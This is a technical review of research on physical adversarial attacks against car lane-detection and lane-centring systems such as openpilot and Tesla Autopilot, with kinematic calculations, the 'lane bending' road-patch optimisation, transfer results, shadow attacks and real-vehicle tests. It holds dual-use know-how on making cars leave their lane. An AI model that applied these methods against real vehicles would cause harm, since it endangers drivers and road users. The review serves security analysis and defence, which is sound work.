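Lateral acceleration is the speed *v* squared times the wheel angle, divided by the wheelbase *L*. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, integrate this equation for a constant steering error *δ* and find that after *T* seconds the car is *v*²*δT*²/(2*L*) metres off course. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the distance off course for the same steering error and time.

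### One bad frame

We can use the bicycle model to check Sato and colleagues' figure of 0.3 mm for one bad frame. We assume a car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 m/s) with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, a steering ratio of 15 and a camera running at 20 frames a second.

openpilot limits the steering wheel to 0.25° of turn every 10 ms, so it can turn by at most 1.25° in one 50 ms frame. At the road wheels that is 0.083°, or 0.00145 radians, and the lateral acceleration is 20.1² × 0.00145 / 2.7, about 0.22 m/s². If the car had this acceleration for the whole frame, it would move ½ × 0.22 × 0.05² metres sideways, just under 0.3 mm. The angle actually builds up during the frame, so the movement is nearer 0.1 mm.

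The bad frame also leaves the car's heading off by about 0.03°. Even if the steering wheel returns to the centre during the next frame, the car drifts sideways at roughly 1 cm a second until the controller corrects the heading. A working system makes that correction in a small fraction of the time the car would need to reach the lane line.

Sato and colleagues argue that a single bad frame is harmless because the limit on steering changes stops it from producing a very large steering angle. The bicycle model supports this only in part. If the steering wheel could jump to 90° at once, the model gives a sideways movement of about 2 cm before the next frame. The heading error of about 2.2° is more serious, because it would carry the car out of a highway lane in about another second if nothing corrected it. So even without the limit, a single bad frame would take the car out of its lane only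 if the following frames were also wrong or the correction was slow.

### An error that persists

Now suppose that every frame is false in the same direction, and the steering wheel keeps turning as fast as the limit allows. That is 25° a second at the steering wheel, or *ω* = 0.029 radians a second at the road wheels. The wheel angle after *t* seconds is *ωt*, and integrating the acceleration twice gives the lateral deviation:

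*y* = *v*²*ωt*³/(6*L*)

| False frames in a row | Time | Steering-wheel angle | Lateral acceleration | Lateral deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 1.25° | 0.2 m/s² | 0.1 mm |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 6.25° | 1.1 m/s² | 1 cm |
| 10 | 0.50 s | 12.5° | 2.2 m/s² | 9 cm |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 18.75° | 3.3 m/s² | 31 cm |
| 20 | 1.00 s | 25° | 4.4 m/s² | 73 cm |

The car reaches the 0.735 m highway threshold after about 1.0 s. Deviation grows with the cube of time, so a driver would see little movement for most of that second. The car moves sideways about 1 cm in the first five frames and about 42 cm in the last five.

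The cube also means that extra room buys little time. On a local road, where the threshold is 0.285 m, the car gets there in 0.73 s, only about a quarter sooner. A car that starts slightly off-centre makes even less difference. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of driving by cars on the market, reports typical centring errors of around 0.15 m in normal conditions, mostly below 0.1 m. Starting 0.15 m nearer the line shortens the highway time from 1.0 s to 0.93 s. (*OpenLKA* calculates these errors from the lane lines that an openpilot device detects, so its method could also go wrong if a false lane fooled that device.)

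Simulations in the first paper by Sato and colleagues give a rough check on the formula. Their car left its lane, by their earlier threshold of 0.745 m, after 1.3 s at 72 km/h, 1.0 s at 105 km/h and 0.9 s at 126 km/h. With the assumptions above, the formula gives 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 s. The simulated car took about 1.3 times as long at all three speeds, so the formula predicts the effect of speed well but somewhat underestimates the time. This is probably because the steering did not turn at its maximum rate from the first false frame onwards, but three runs are too few to be sure.

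The car can reach the line after the false lane has ended. When correct lines return, the steering wheel is still turned and the car is still moving sideways, and the steering limit slows the recovery. Suppose the false lane lasts *t*₀ seconds at the maximum steering rate, and the controller then steers back as fast as the same limit allows. Integrating until the sideways movement stops gives a peak deviation of 1.94 *v*²*ωt*₀³/*L*, almost twelve times the deviation at the end of the false lane. In the example, the peak reaches 0.735 m if *t*₀ is only 0.44 s, or about nine frames. The car is 6 cm off course when the ninth false frame ends, and it reaches the line about a second later even though every later frame is correct. A car that can straighten its wheels faster than it can turn them away from straight would recover sooner.

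### What the calculation leaves out

The bicycle model assumes that tyres don't slip. A real tyre has to slip slightly to push a car sideways, so most cars turn less at speed than the formula predicts. The model also leaves out the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels, the road's sideways slope, and the springs that let the body roll. Sato and colleagues cite an average position error of around 0.08 m for the model when a controller acts ten times a second.

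The calculation also omits the cap on lateral acceleration that many lane-centring systems have. After one second the formula gives a lateral acceleration of 4.4 m/s², close to half the acceleration of gravity. A lower cap would stop the steering angle from growing, and the deviation would then increase with the square of time instead of the cube. Most of these omissions mean a real car would take longer than 1.0 s to reach the line.

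The nine-frame example depends less on extreme steering, since its lateral acceleration never exceeds about 2.7 m/s², even during the recovery. Its weak point is assuming that the detector's error is large enough for the controller to command the maximum steering rate in all nine frames. The earlier path error of 0.5 m at 20 m would be too small for that under pure pursuit, because the controller would command only 5.8° at the steering wheel, which the steering reaches in about a quarter of a second.

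### How the next image can sustain or correct the error

So far the error has been fixed, but in a closed loop it can change as the car moves. If the car turns right, the real lane lines move left in the picture, and a detector that still finds them places the lane centre to the left, so the controller steers back. This feedback keeps a car centred on a normal road. In simulations that Sato and colleagues ran with openpilot 0.6.6, the car started up to 95% of the way from the lane centre to the point where it would touch the line. Each time, it first steered back towards the centre, before the altered road surface took effect.

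A false lane can leave this correction working or disable it, depending on whether the error stays fixed on the road or moves with the car. Suppose a pure-pursuit controller aims 20 m ahead at 45 mph, and the path error is again 0.5 m because the detector always places the lane centre that far to the right of the true centre. The steering straightens as the car approaches the false centre. According to the bicycle model, the car overshoots by about 2 cm and then settles 0.5 m off-centre, which keeps it inside a highway lane but puts it over the line on a local road.

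Suppose instead that the detector reports the path 0.5 m to the right of the car's straight-ahead direction in every frame, however far the car has already moved. In any single frame at the start, this error is identical to the previous one. But the car never gets closer to the false path, so the steering stays turned and the car continues along the 400 m arc, passing 0.735 m of sideways movement after about 1.3 s.

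In practice, false lanes probably fall somewhere between these cases, because an altered piece of road stays where it is but looks different from each new position. As the car turns, the alteration may move to the centre of the view and strengthen the false lane, or the angle may change so much that the detector finds the real lines again. An attacker has to allow for these changes. When Sato and colleagues optimised a road-surface pattern for single frames, without modelling how the car would respond, its success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower than that of a pattern designed for the whole sequence.

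Earlier frames also affect later ones inside the software. The openpilot network passed 512 numbers from each frame to the next. This memory can help the detector ignore one bad frame, but after several bad frames it may carry part of the false lane into a good frame.

### Why persistence matters more than size

An error that keeps changing direction does little harm, even if it is large. In the worked example, if frames alternate between a false lane that pulls the steering right and a correction back to the centre, the steering wheel only moves between 0° and 1.25°, however large the demanded angle. After one second, the car is about 5 cm off course, compared with 73 cm when every frame pulls the same way.

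A small error that keeps its direction is much more dangerous. Ghalan and colleagues calculated the constant steering error that would move a simulated Tesla Model 3 sideways by 0.668 m, enough to touch the lane line. They assumed the error would last 1.85 s before the car corrected it or left the lane, a value they fitted to their simulated drives. At 20 mph, the car could tolerate an error of 0.84° at the road wheels. The same calculation at 45 mph gives only 0.17°, or about 2.5° at the steering wheel if the steering ratio is 15.

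They then tested which kind of error predicts a lane departure, using small networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. From each network's parameters, they calculated the largest average steering error that fog, night or low sun could cause along a route, and compared it with the tolerance. This comparison matched the outcome of the simulated drives in ten of twelve cases. When they used the error on the single worst frame instead of the average, the test rejected networks that had stayed in their lane. Changing the threshold could not fix this, because the worst-frame error ranked two of the cases in the wrong order.

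The calculation and the drive disagreed in two cases, where the car stayed in its lane but the calculation did not find the network safe. The calculation let the strength of the fog or darkness vary along the road, so every frame could push the steering in the same direction. This raised the average error to about 1.2 times the tolerance, although no constant strength along the whole route would have taken the car out of its lane. Fog or darkness is unlikely to vary this way by chance, but an attacker would try to steer the car consistently to one side.

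To test for false lanes, the method would have to average the error over a moving window of a second or less. Ghalan and colleagues averaged it over a whole route, which makes sense for fog that covers the whole road, but a false lane that lasts half a second would almost vanish in an average over several minutes of driving.

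## Why an attacker who controls part of the scene can still steer the car

The attack that replaced all of LaneNet's lanes could change every pixel, but someone who alters a piece of road has much less control. Xu and colleagues also tested this weaker attack with a patch of 100 × 100 pixels, about 7% of their 512 × 288 image, in which the pixels could take any value. The mean IoU between the reported lanes and the target was 0.205, compared with 0.720 for the whole-image attack. A second patch, which shrank with distance as a road marking would, scored lower still. Both patches changed LaneNet's output only near the patch, but Xu and colleagues write that the effect is enough to cause "rogue vehicle behavior".

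This is an inference, because the researchers ran no controller and no car moved, even in simulation. They also didn't fit a curve to the patched output. They took the curve from the attacker's target when they prepared lanes for their checking network. When they write that an attack can "fatally" disrupt lane detection, they mean that the detector stops working properly, not that anyone dies.

Detection errors don't always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could still fail to affect the complete driving system. For lane centring, though, there are good reasons to think a local error can be enough to affect steering, and other researchers have tested this with a controller.

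### How a local error spreads

A network can detect a long piece of the false line even when the IoU is low. Suppose the target line covers 1,000 pixels, and the patch makes the network mark 300 of them while it still marks 460 pixels of the real lines elsewhere. The IoU is then 300/(1,000 + 460), or about 0.205, even though 30% of the false line is in place.

The patch can also cover a larger share of a lane line than 7%. It spans 100 of the image's 288 rows. If the road fills the lower 60% of the image, a lane line crosses about 173 rows, and the patch can cover more than half of them.

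Curve fitting then carries the error beyond the patch. Software usually fits a polynomial by least squares, which means choosing the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the detected points. Sato and colleagues write the solution as:

*ξ* = (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ*P*

*P* lists the sideways positions of the points, *V* is a matrix of powers of their distances ahead, and *ξ* contains the polynomial's coefficients. Every point contributes to every coefficient, so moving a few points changes the whole curve.

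For example, take a straight lane line with one detected point every 5 m, from 5 m to 55 m ahead. An attack moves the points at 10, 15 and 20 m sideways by 1 m and leaves the other eight alone. A cubic fitted to all eleven points has these errors:

| Distance ahead | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m | 30 m | 40 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the points | 0 | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
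| Error in the curve | 0.31 m | 0.66 m | 0.78 m | 0.72 m | 0.53 m | 0.28 m | −0.16 m | −0.13 m |

Fitting the curve reduces the error where the points moved but introduces error elsewhere. At 25 m, where the detected points were correct, the curve is half a metre off.

This may be enough to steer the car, because a controller doesn't use all parts of the curve equally. A pure-pursuit controller that aims 20 m ahead uses only the path's position there. If the other lane line is correct, the path at that distance is wrong by half of 0.72 m, or 0.36 m. At 45 mph, this error turns the steering wheel of the car in the earlier examples by about 4°. Only three of the 22 detected points are wrong, but the car would reach the highway threshold of 0.735 m in about 1.5 s if the error lasted that long, which is a big assumption, and kept its position relative to the car.

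### Bending the desired path

Sato and colleagues designed their attack to make the error last. They wanted a pattern on part of the road surface that would push the car out of its lane as quickly as possible. Optimising the pattern for the steering angle doesn't work well, because the steps that turn lane lines into a steering angle generally aren't differentiable, so the attacker can't calculate how a small change to a pixel would alter the steering.

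They therefore aimed at the desired path, which comes just before the controller and which they could write as a differentiable function of the detected points. Leaving out a term that keeps the pattern faint, the attacker maximises

Σₜ Σ_d *ρ*′ₜ(*d*)

where *ρ*ₜ(*d*) is the sideways position of the desired path *d* metres ahead in frame *t*, and *ρ*′ₜ(*d*) is its slope at that point. To push the car the other way, the attacker minimises the same sum. Sato and colleagues call this "lane bending". Targeting the slope makes sense, because a path that only shifts sideways still points along the road.

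The other difficulty is that the system is a closed loop, so the car's response to the pattern changes the images that follow. The optimisation takes thousands of steps, which makes testing each candidate pattern with a real car impractical. Instead, the researchers started with a recorded drive, converted its images to a bird's-eye view and inserted the pattern. They ran the lane detector and controller, used the bicycle model to calculate where the car would go, and shifted and rotated the next image to match. This let them improve the pattern for the whole sequence of frames at once.

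The real lane lines stayed visible and were always brighter than the pattern. A driver would still see the correct lane, and a detector that relied only on the brightest lines would still detect it.

### Results on recorded roads

The main test attacked openpilot 0.7.0 using 40 ten-second clips of human driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. For each clip, the researchers computed one pattern to push the car left and another to push it right, which gave 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car reached the lane-departure threshold for that type of road within 2.5 s.

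With the faintest patterns, the attack succeeded in 78 of 80 scenarios (97.5%), and successful attacks took 0.903 s on average. At two stronger settings it succeeded every time, in slightly less than 0.89 s. The bicycle model predicts that the attack would take about 0.7 to 1.0 s if the steering wheel turned as fast as openpilot allows, so the false lanes probably kept the controller close to that limit for most of that time.

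The researchers then varied how much of the road the attacker could alter and compared their method with two simpler ones. One optimised the pattern for a single frame without modelling the car's response. The other drew one straight white line, the best they found after trying every line on a grid of start and end points.

| Length of altered road | Pattern optimised for the whole drive | Pattern optimised for one frame | Best single drawn line |
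|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Second | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| Third | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| Longest | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

All three methods became less effective as the area shrank, but the simpler two lost almost all their effect. At the shortest length, the attack succeeded in two-thirds of scenarios when it modelled the car's movement and in none when it didn't. This is the best evidence that controlling part of the scene can be enough to steer the car, as long as the attacker can predict how the car will respond.

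Drawn lines worked poorly against openpilot 0.7.0 but well against at least one other detector. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, a drawn line succeeded against LaneATT in 90% of scenarios, even though all were on highways, where the car has to move furthest. Two features of openpilot 0.7.0 might explain its resistance. Its network used information from earlier frames, and its software mixed a separately predicted driving path into the desired path. The four detectors in the later comparison didn't use earlier frames, and their cars steered only by the midpoint between the lines. Neither study isolated the effect of these features.

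The recorded-road tests used the same kind of simulation to generate the patterns and to evaluate them, which could overstate the attack's success rate. Sato and colleagues checked this by adding random errors to the car's position at every control step. Even when the car's track differed from the predicted one by about a metre on average, 95% of attacks succeeded. When they varied the car's starting point within the lane, the success rate fell from nearly 100% near the centre to 88% at one edge.

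In those tests, the researchers added the patterns digitally to recorded images. To check whether a pattern would also work through a real camera, they pointed openpilot's own device at a 1:12 scale model of a road. Openpilot computed a steering angle of 0.9° to the right without the pattern and 24.5° to the left with it, close to the 23.4° predicted in simulation. Under twelve levels of light, the angle stayed between about 20° and 24.5° to the left. The brightest level matched midday under heavy cloud, roughly a hundredth of the intensity of direct sun, so the experiment didn't cover glare or hard shadows. The researchers also tried 45 camera positions, at different distances from the pattern and offsets from the lane centre, and the angle was more than 23° to the left at every one. The detected lanes also stayed bent while the camera was moving, but nobody in this study drove a car over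 an altered road.

### Simulated collisions

Sato and colleagues simulated a highway with a concrete barrier beside the lane and a local road with an oncoming truck in the next lane. The car ran openpilot 0.6.6 and approached from 18 starting positions.

With the pattern on the road, the car hit the barrier or the truck every time. On average, it moved 0.76 m sideways in 0.97 s at 65 mph on the highway, and 0.55 m in 1.36 s at 45 mph on the local road. Without the pattern, its greatest deviation averaged less than 2 cm, so the attack clearly caused the collisions.

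The 100% collision rate depends on the choice of scene. A shift of 0.76 m takes the car only 2.5 cm past the point where it touches the line, so the barrier must have stood almost on the edge of the lane. On a road with a wide shoulder, the same error would first have put the car on the shoulder and left more time to recover. The altered stretch was also longer than any in the recorded-road tests. The simulation had no driver and no automatic emergency braking, although the braking was examined in a separate trial with a real car.

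### Patterns that work on other detectors

The optimised patterns described so far all relied on full knowledge of the detector. To see how much this mattered, Sato and colleagues attacked three versions of openpilot's detector with considerably different designs. The oldest, from version 0.5.9, had 58% fewer parameters than the one in 0.7.0 and a simpler kind of memory. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios on each version. Patterns computed for one version and tried on another succeeded 63% of the time on average.

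The three networks came from one company, which probably made transfer easier. But patterns also transferred among the four detector families in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. There, an optimised pattern pushed the car out of its lane in 48% to 95% of scenarios when used against a detector it wasn't built for. These figures count departures on either side, and some cars left their lane even without an attack, so the true effect is somewhat smaller.

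An attacker can also try to optimise a pattern directly on an unknown detector by submitting images and observing the output. In the same study, the car left its lane on the intended side in 25% to 53% of scenarios under this attack, compared with 48% to 78% when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Keeping a detector's parameters secret therefore reduces the risk but leaves it substantial.

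### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

An IoU of 0.205 describes an image, and the benchmark scores that researchers use to rank lane detectors do the same. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* proposes measuring the car's movement instead. Its main metric, the end-to-end lateral deviation, is the greatest distance between the car and the lane centre during a short simulated drive:

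max |*L*ₜ − *C*ₜ|, for all frames *t* up to *T*

Here *L*ₜ and *C*ₜ are the sideways positions of the car and the lane centre at frame *t*. The researchers set *T* to 20 frames, or one second. Unlike the lateral deviation defined earlier, this metric is measured from the lane centre.

Researchers marked the lane lines by hand in 2,000 frames from 100 recorded scenarios to calculate accuracy and deviation on the same roads. The openpilot 0.6.6 controller steered using the output of each of the four detectors, with and without an optimised pattern on the road.

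| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Greatest distance from centre, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Greatest distance from centre, attack | Correlation of accuracy and distance, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m | −0.13 |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m | −0.24 |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m | −0.27 |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m | 0.08 |

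Under attack, UltraFast and PolyLaneNet were almost equally accurate, but the car using UltraFast strayed 1.5 times as far from the centre. The last column gives the correlation between accuracy and distance across scenarios. A value of −1 would mean that higher accuracy always went with a proportionally smaller distance, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Accuracy accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in distance, calculated by squaring the correlation.

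Without an attack, the correlations were stronger, between −0.57 and −0.65. Distance from the centre is an error, so the correlation should be negative if accurate detection helps the car stay centred. The researchers instead take the negative values as a sign that chasing higher accuracy may have made driving worse, which seems mistaken. The results support the narrower criticism that accuracy is a moderately useful guide to how well the car stays centred on ordinary roads, but nearly useless under attack.

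Accuracy gives equal weight to near and distant points, which is one reason it is a poor guide to how far the car deviates under attack. Measuring errors in metres from above, instead of in pixels, doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers tried this, the average correlation with the car's deviation under attack was only 0.29. Points far ahead tend to have the largest errors in metres but affect the steering least. The researchers doubted that any fixed set of weights would work well without simulating the controller.

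Their second metric needs only one camera frame. The simulated car steers by the detected lines in that frame, then by the true lane centre for a few more frames, and the metric is how far it gets from the centre. Under attack, this correlated with the full simulation at 0.93 or above for all four detectors. Without an attack, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. Part of the agreement under attack probably arises because each calculation started from where the attack had already taken the car.

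Retraining can also change the driving-oriented ranking. PolyLaneNet looked the most robust, with a distance of 0.38 m under attack. After more training on roads like those in the test, it drove better without an attack, but its distance under attack rose to 0.54 m, slightly worse than SCNN's 0.52 m. A carmaker would need to repeat the driving test after every retraining, with and without attacks.

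### What limits partial control

Distance is the first obstacle for the attacker, because a piece of road far ahead takes up very little of the image. On a flat road, a point *Z* metres away appears *fh*/*Z* pixels below the horizon, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels and *h* is its height in metres. With *f* at 1,000 and the camera 1.2 m above the road, the stretch from 10 to 20 m ahead covers 60 rows of the image, while the stretch from 40 to 50 m covers only six. An attacker who alters only the farther stretch therefore has few pixels with which to change the detector's output.

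As the car gets closer, the altered area grows in the image but soon passes out of view beneath the car. At 45 mph and 20 frames a second, the car advances about a metre per frame, so each extra metre of altered road keeps the alteration in view for roughly one more frame. This helps explain why the success rates in the earlier table rise with length. A short alteration has to produce a strong false lane almost at once and keep it pointing the same way as the view changes. Sideways movement builds up slowly at first, so losing even a few frames can leave the car inside its lane.

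An attack doesn't always need to last over many frames. In simulations of driving networks that don't use separate lane detectors, *AD²* (2026) found that attacks on intermittent frames were enough to degrade driving significantly. However, those attackers interfered with the camera's signal, and degraded driving includes more than leaving the lane. An altered region can also stay in view for much longer if another vehicle in traffic carries it, as in *Beyond Crash* (2026).

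A pattern that works on one road may not work on another, and Sato and colleagues computed a new one for each of their 80 scenarios. *Off the Rails* (2026) gives some idea of how much harder it is to make a general-purpose patch, although it covers planners that go directly from images to a driving path. On one recorded drive, a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners, while a random texture had no consistent effect. Across all the recorded drives, however, patches lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%. The same planner did much worse when the attacker could change the image digitally, so its resistance to patches doesn't prove general robustness.

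Filtering the image does little to limit such attacks. Sato and colleagues tried five methods, including compression, blurring and added noise. When the filters were set so that the car still stayed in its lane in every scenario without an attack, 99% to 100% of attacks succeeded. Filters like these work best against faint changes spread across an image, but a patch is a noticeable change confined to one area.

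An online survey suggests that most drivers wouldn't see a visible patch on the road as a reason to take over from the lane-centring system, which would leave them only the time after the car begins to turn. The researchers showed 100 people pictures of an altered local road and asked whether they would take over. With the most conspicuous pattern, fewer than 20% said they would do so 2.5 s before the car was due to leave its lane. With fainter patterns, the figure was below 15%, about the same as for a plain area with no pattern. The respondents were judging from pictures and hadn't felt the car begin to turn.

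## False lanes on real roads: staged attacks and a fatal crash

The results so far come from simulated roads, recorded drives, photographs and a scale model. Only a few researchers have let a real car steer itself by a false lane. The three tests described here have no reported number of runs, so they show that the whole chain from camera to steering wheel can fail, but not how often.

### A Tesla in the oncoming lane

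In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Security Lab, the security research group of the Chinese internet company Tencent, describes tests on a Model S 75 with Autopilot software version 2018.6.1. One large neural network produced a lane map along with many other outputs. The software searched this map for lines along a virtual grid, gave each line a set of control points and filtered out lines it classified as false. It then placed the remaining lines on a wider map of the car's surroundings, which the controller used to determine the car's path.

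The researchers chose an intersection, where the car has no painted lines to follow until it reaches the other side, and added a few small markings to the ground. Autopilot joined the markings into a line, which its filter did not remove, and treated it as a continuation of the right-hand edge of its lane. The false line led towards the wrong side of the road. Halfway across, the car detected the real centre line ahead, which should have been on its left. Autopilot took it for the right-hand edge of the lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic.

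By the end of this sequence, the car can stay off course without a false line. The detector can place the centre line correctly while the car is well centred between real lines in the wrong lane. In the earlier calculations, the controller used the real lines to steer back once the false lane had gone, but at the intersection the same feedback kept the car in the wrong lane after the false lane had led it there.

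Hiding a real line was much harder. The researchers first altered images inside the car's computer, where heavy noise along the left line erased it from the network's output but lighter noise changed almost nothing. They then altered a real road surface and made the left line vanish from the car's display, but they judged that a driver would notice even the smallest change that worked. They concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust to this kind of attack, and suspected that the company had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines. By contrast, the whole-image attack on LaneNet erased every line with changes that a person would hardly notice. The difficulty therefore probably depends on both the network and how much of the image the attacker controls.

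The training that made lines hard to hide may also have made them easy to fake, because a network that can complete a line from worn fragments is more likely to complete one from added fragments. Suppose the software reports any line that scores above 0.5, and a badly worn line scores 0.6 while a row of false marks scores 0.55. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would remove the false line, but the car would also lose its lane wherever the paint is that worn.

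Tencent Keen Security Lab also used a software flaw to take over the Autopilot computer and steer the car with a gamepad. Tesla fixed that flaw in release 2018.24. The fix did not address the false-lane attack, which did not require hacking the car that followed the lane.

### How little it takes to create a line

In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues examined the same car model and software version as the 2019 work, and several of them worked at Keen Security Lab. Their study adds a lot of detail to the 2019 result but doesn't independently confirm it.

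They wanted to find the faintest change that would still produce a strong false lane. They had no access to gradients, so they changed the camera image, read the lane map that came out and let a search program keep the changes that worked best. Their score for a change *x* was:

*S*(*x*) = *V*_lane(*x*) / *V*_perturb(*x*)

*V*_lane is the total brightness of the false line in the network's output, where a brighter pixel means the network is more confident. *V*_perturb is the total brightness added to the camera image. A faint change that creates a strong line gets a high score, and a change that creates no line gets zero.

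The researchers tried this on images of five places where the network had detected no line on the side they were testing. The best changes scored between 108 and 579, meaning that each unit of brightness added to the input produced at least 108 units of false lane in the output. The lane map has less than a quarter as many pixels as the camera image, so its size can't explain the difference. Jing and colleagues call the network over-sensitive. It recognised lines well, but it also detected them from too little evidence.

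The researchers then put markings on real ground and recorded 60 frames as the car approached. The network detected the false line during much of the approach, in both bright and dark surroundings. To find suitable markings, the researchers needed a similar car whose software they could access, so that they could swap images and read the results. An ordinary attacker would find this difficult, but would not have to tamper with the car that later drives past the markings.

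In the last test, Autopilot steered the car across an intersection at an average speed of just over 40 km/h. The car moved 5.1 m off course into the oncoming lane and kept going in the wrong direction. That deviation is about seven times the 0.735 m that takes a car to the edge of a highway lane.

The researchers estimate that the car moved those 5.1 m in 0.918 s, which is almost certainly too short. A car that starts by driving straight ahead would need a sideways acceleration of 2 × 5.1 / 0.918², or about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The estimate does fit a car already travelling at 30° to the road, which would cover 5.1 / sin 30° = 10.2 m in 0.918 s at 40 km/h. At a realistic sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the movement would take about 1.8 s. The correction doesn't affect the main result, that the car changed lanes, but it weakens the claim that a driver would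 have had no time to react.

Jing and colleagues sent Tesla their method and videos. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour while Autopilot was steering, and stressed that drivers must still pay full attention. That requirement is usual for a Level 2 system, and it leaves the driver as the main safeguard. Tesla didn't mention any plan to fix the weakness.

Both studies used software from 2018. They are good evidence that a production car could follow a false lane into oncoming traffic, but weak evidence about the Teslas on sale now.

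### Bright strips in a shadow

An attacker can also create a false lane with light. Nassi and colleagues had already tested Tesla's lane detection with projected images, but Jing and colleagues say this attack works only in the dark and is easy for the driver to notice. The 2026 version of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* describes a daylight method that makes lane detectors mistake bright strips inside a shadow for painted lines.

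The researchers blame a step called shadow removal, which tries to restore the normal brightness of shaded road before the network looks for lines. This step may treat a bright strip inside the shadow as ordinary sunlit road and leave it standing out. They tested CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet on altered images. All three detectors reported false lines, but most of the 2,000 patterns in one large trial failed. In that trial, 403 patterns (20%) fooled TwinLiteNet, 263 (13%) fooled CLRerNet and 211 (11%) fooled HybridNets.

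They next reduced the contrast between the strip and the surrounding shadow in the successful cases, without changing anything else in the image. The false line disappeared in 99.3% of cases for TwinLiteNet, 99.1% for HybridNets and 84.4% for CLRerNet. The same adjustment to another piece of road of similar size removed the line in only 18.1%, 4.3% and 1.5% of cases, respectively. This well-designed control is strong evidence that local contrast causes the error. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show that shadow removal is responsible, because a network that has learned to detect bright stripes on dark asphalt could make the same mistake without removing shadows.

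The researchers ran openpilot 0.9.5 in a driving simulator to see what a car would do. In one scenario the car had to turn left but went straight, in another it drifted into oncoming traffic, and in the third it left the road. They tried five speeds, from 10 to 60 mph, and several pattern sizes. The violation rate reached 100% in the first two scenarios. With the largest patterns, it averaged 93.33% over all three, or 14 of the 15 combinations of scenario and speed. A rate of 100% for one scenario at one size would therefore mean only five violations out of five.

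A single false line never caused a violation. The car briefly treated the space beside the false line as the lane, then went back to following the real line or the kerb. It left the lane only when there was a false line on each side of it. This fits the earlier calculation, in which one correct line halves the path error, a reduction that is lost when both lines are false.

These results come from much newer software than Sato and colleagues used in their road-patch tests. Version 0.9.5 came after comma.ai switched to models that learn the path directly, so the false lines on the screen may have appeared alongside the bad path without causing it.

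The researchers also moved a Comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot, along a model road 1.65 m long. It reported brighter strips as lane lines sooner. The first error came after 64 cm under the dimmest light and after 10 cm under the brightest, which was about 19 times as strong.

For the full-size test, the researchers mounted the device in a 2022 Honda Civic on private ground laid out like a street. At first the device detected the real lines correctly. It then mistook a bright strip for one lane line and, further on, a second strip for the line on the other side. The car steered between the two strips, left its lane and hit cardboard barriers. The study describes only this sequence and doesn't give the car's speed or the number of attempts.

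The test lane was also very narrow. According to the study, its two real lines were 1.6 m apart, less than half the width of an American highway lane. A Civic is about 1.8 m wide, so if the figure isn't a misprint, the car could not have fitted between the lines, and the test tells us little about leaving a normal lane. It does show that a real camera in sunlight can produce the error and that the car will steer by it.

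A further experiment tested whether people notice the strips. Sixty participants watched driving videos and pressed a key when anything seemed abnormal. They missed the pattern 83.6% of the time overall, with rates of 80% on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. On the clear day, participants raised an alarm in 20% of cases with the pattern, only slightly more than the 14% without it.

However, the car in the attack videos moved at only 8 to 10 km/h, and it was steered by the simulator's own driving software, not openpilot. Participants judged the road by its appearance, with no swerve to warn them. The experiment is good evidence that the strips look harmless, but it doesn't measure how many drivers would fail to correct a car that had begun to leave its lane.

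Sunlight limits how often anyone could use this attack, because the sun must be strong enough and in a usable position. Using five years of records for five American cities, the researchers found that even at a suitable site, these conditions held for only about 2% to 17% of daylight, depending on the city and the set-up.

### Similar errors on unaltered roads

Ordinary objects can cast the same kind of pattern. The 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes the shadows of railings, where sunlight through the gaps forms bright lines on the road that closely resemble lane paint. Overhead wires can have a similar effect. The benchmark contains 14 such illusions in four groups. To choose them, the researchers consulted American and British crash records, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views among the contributing factors.

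Losses differ greatly between the groups, which the averages reported earlier don't show. The next table gives each group's mean loss across the seven detectors, calculated from the published results.

| Group | Examples | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Traffic | Cars, bicycles or pedestrians hiding the lines | 3.0 points | 7.2 points |
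| Reflections | Sun or street lights on a wet road | 6.9 points | 13.4 points |
| Shadows | Fences, railings, wires, street lights | 7.2 points | 12.8 points |

Zhang and colleagues call shadows the most disruptive group, which is true for accuracy, but reflections are slightly worse by F1. F1 is probably the more useful measure for a car that steers by whole lines, although neither predicts how far the car will drift.

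A detector's accuracy on clear roads poorly predicted how well it handled illusions. GANet, a key-point detector, was one of the three most accurate without illusions but lost the most accuracy when they appeared (7.53 points). SCNN lost the least (4.05 points) but was less accurate to begin with. In a small extra trial, GANet's loss rose to 8.9 points when two kinds of illusion appeared together, so the effects were not additive.

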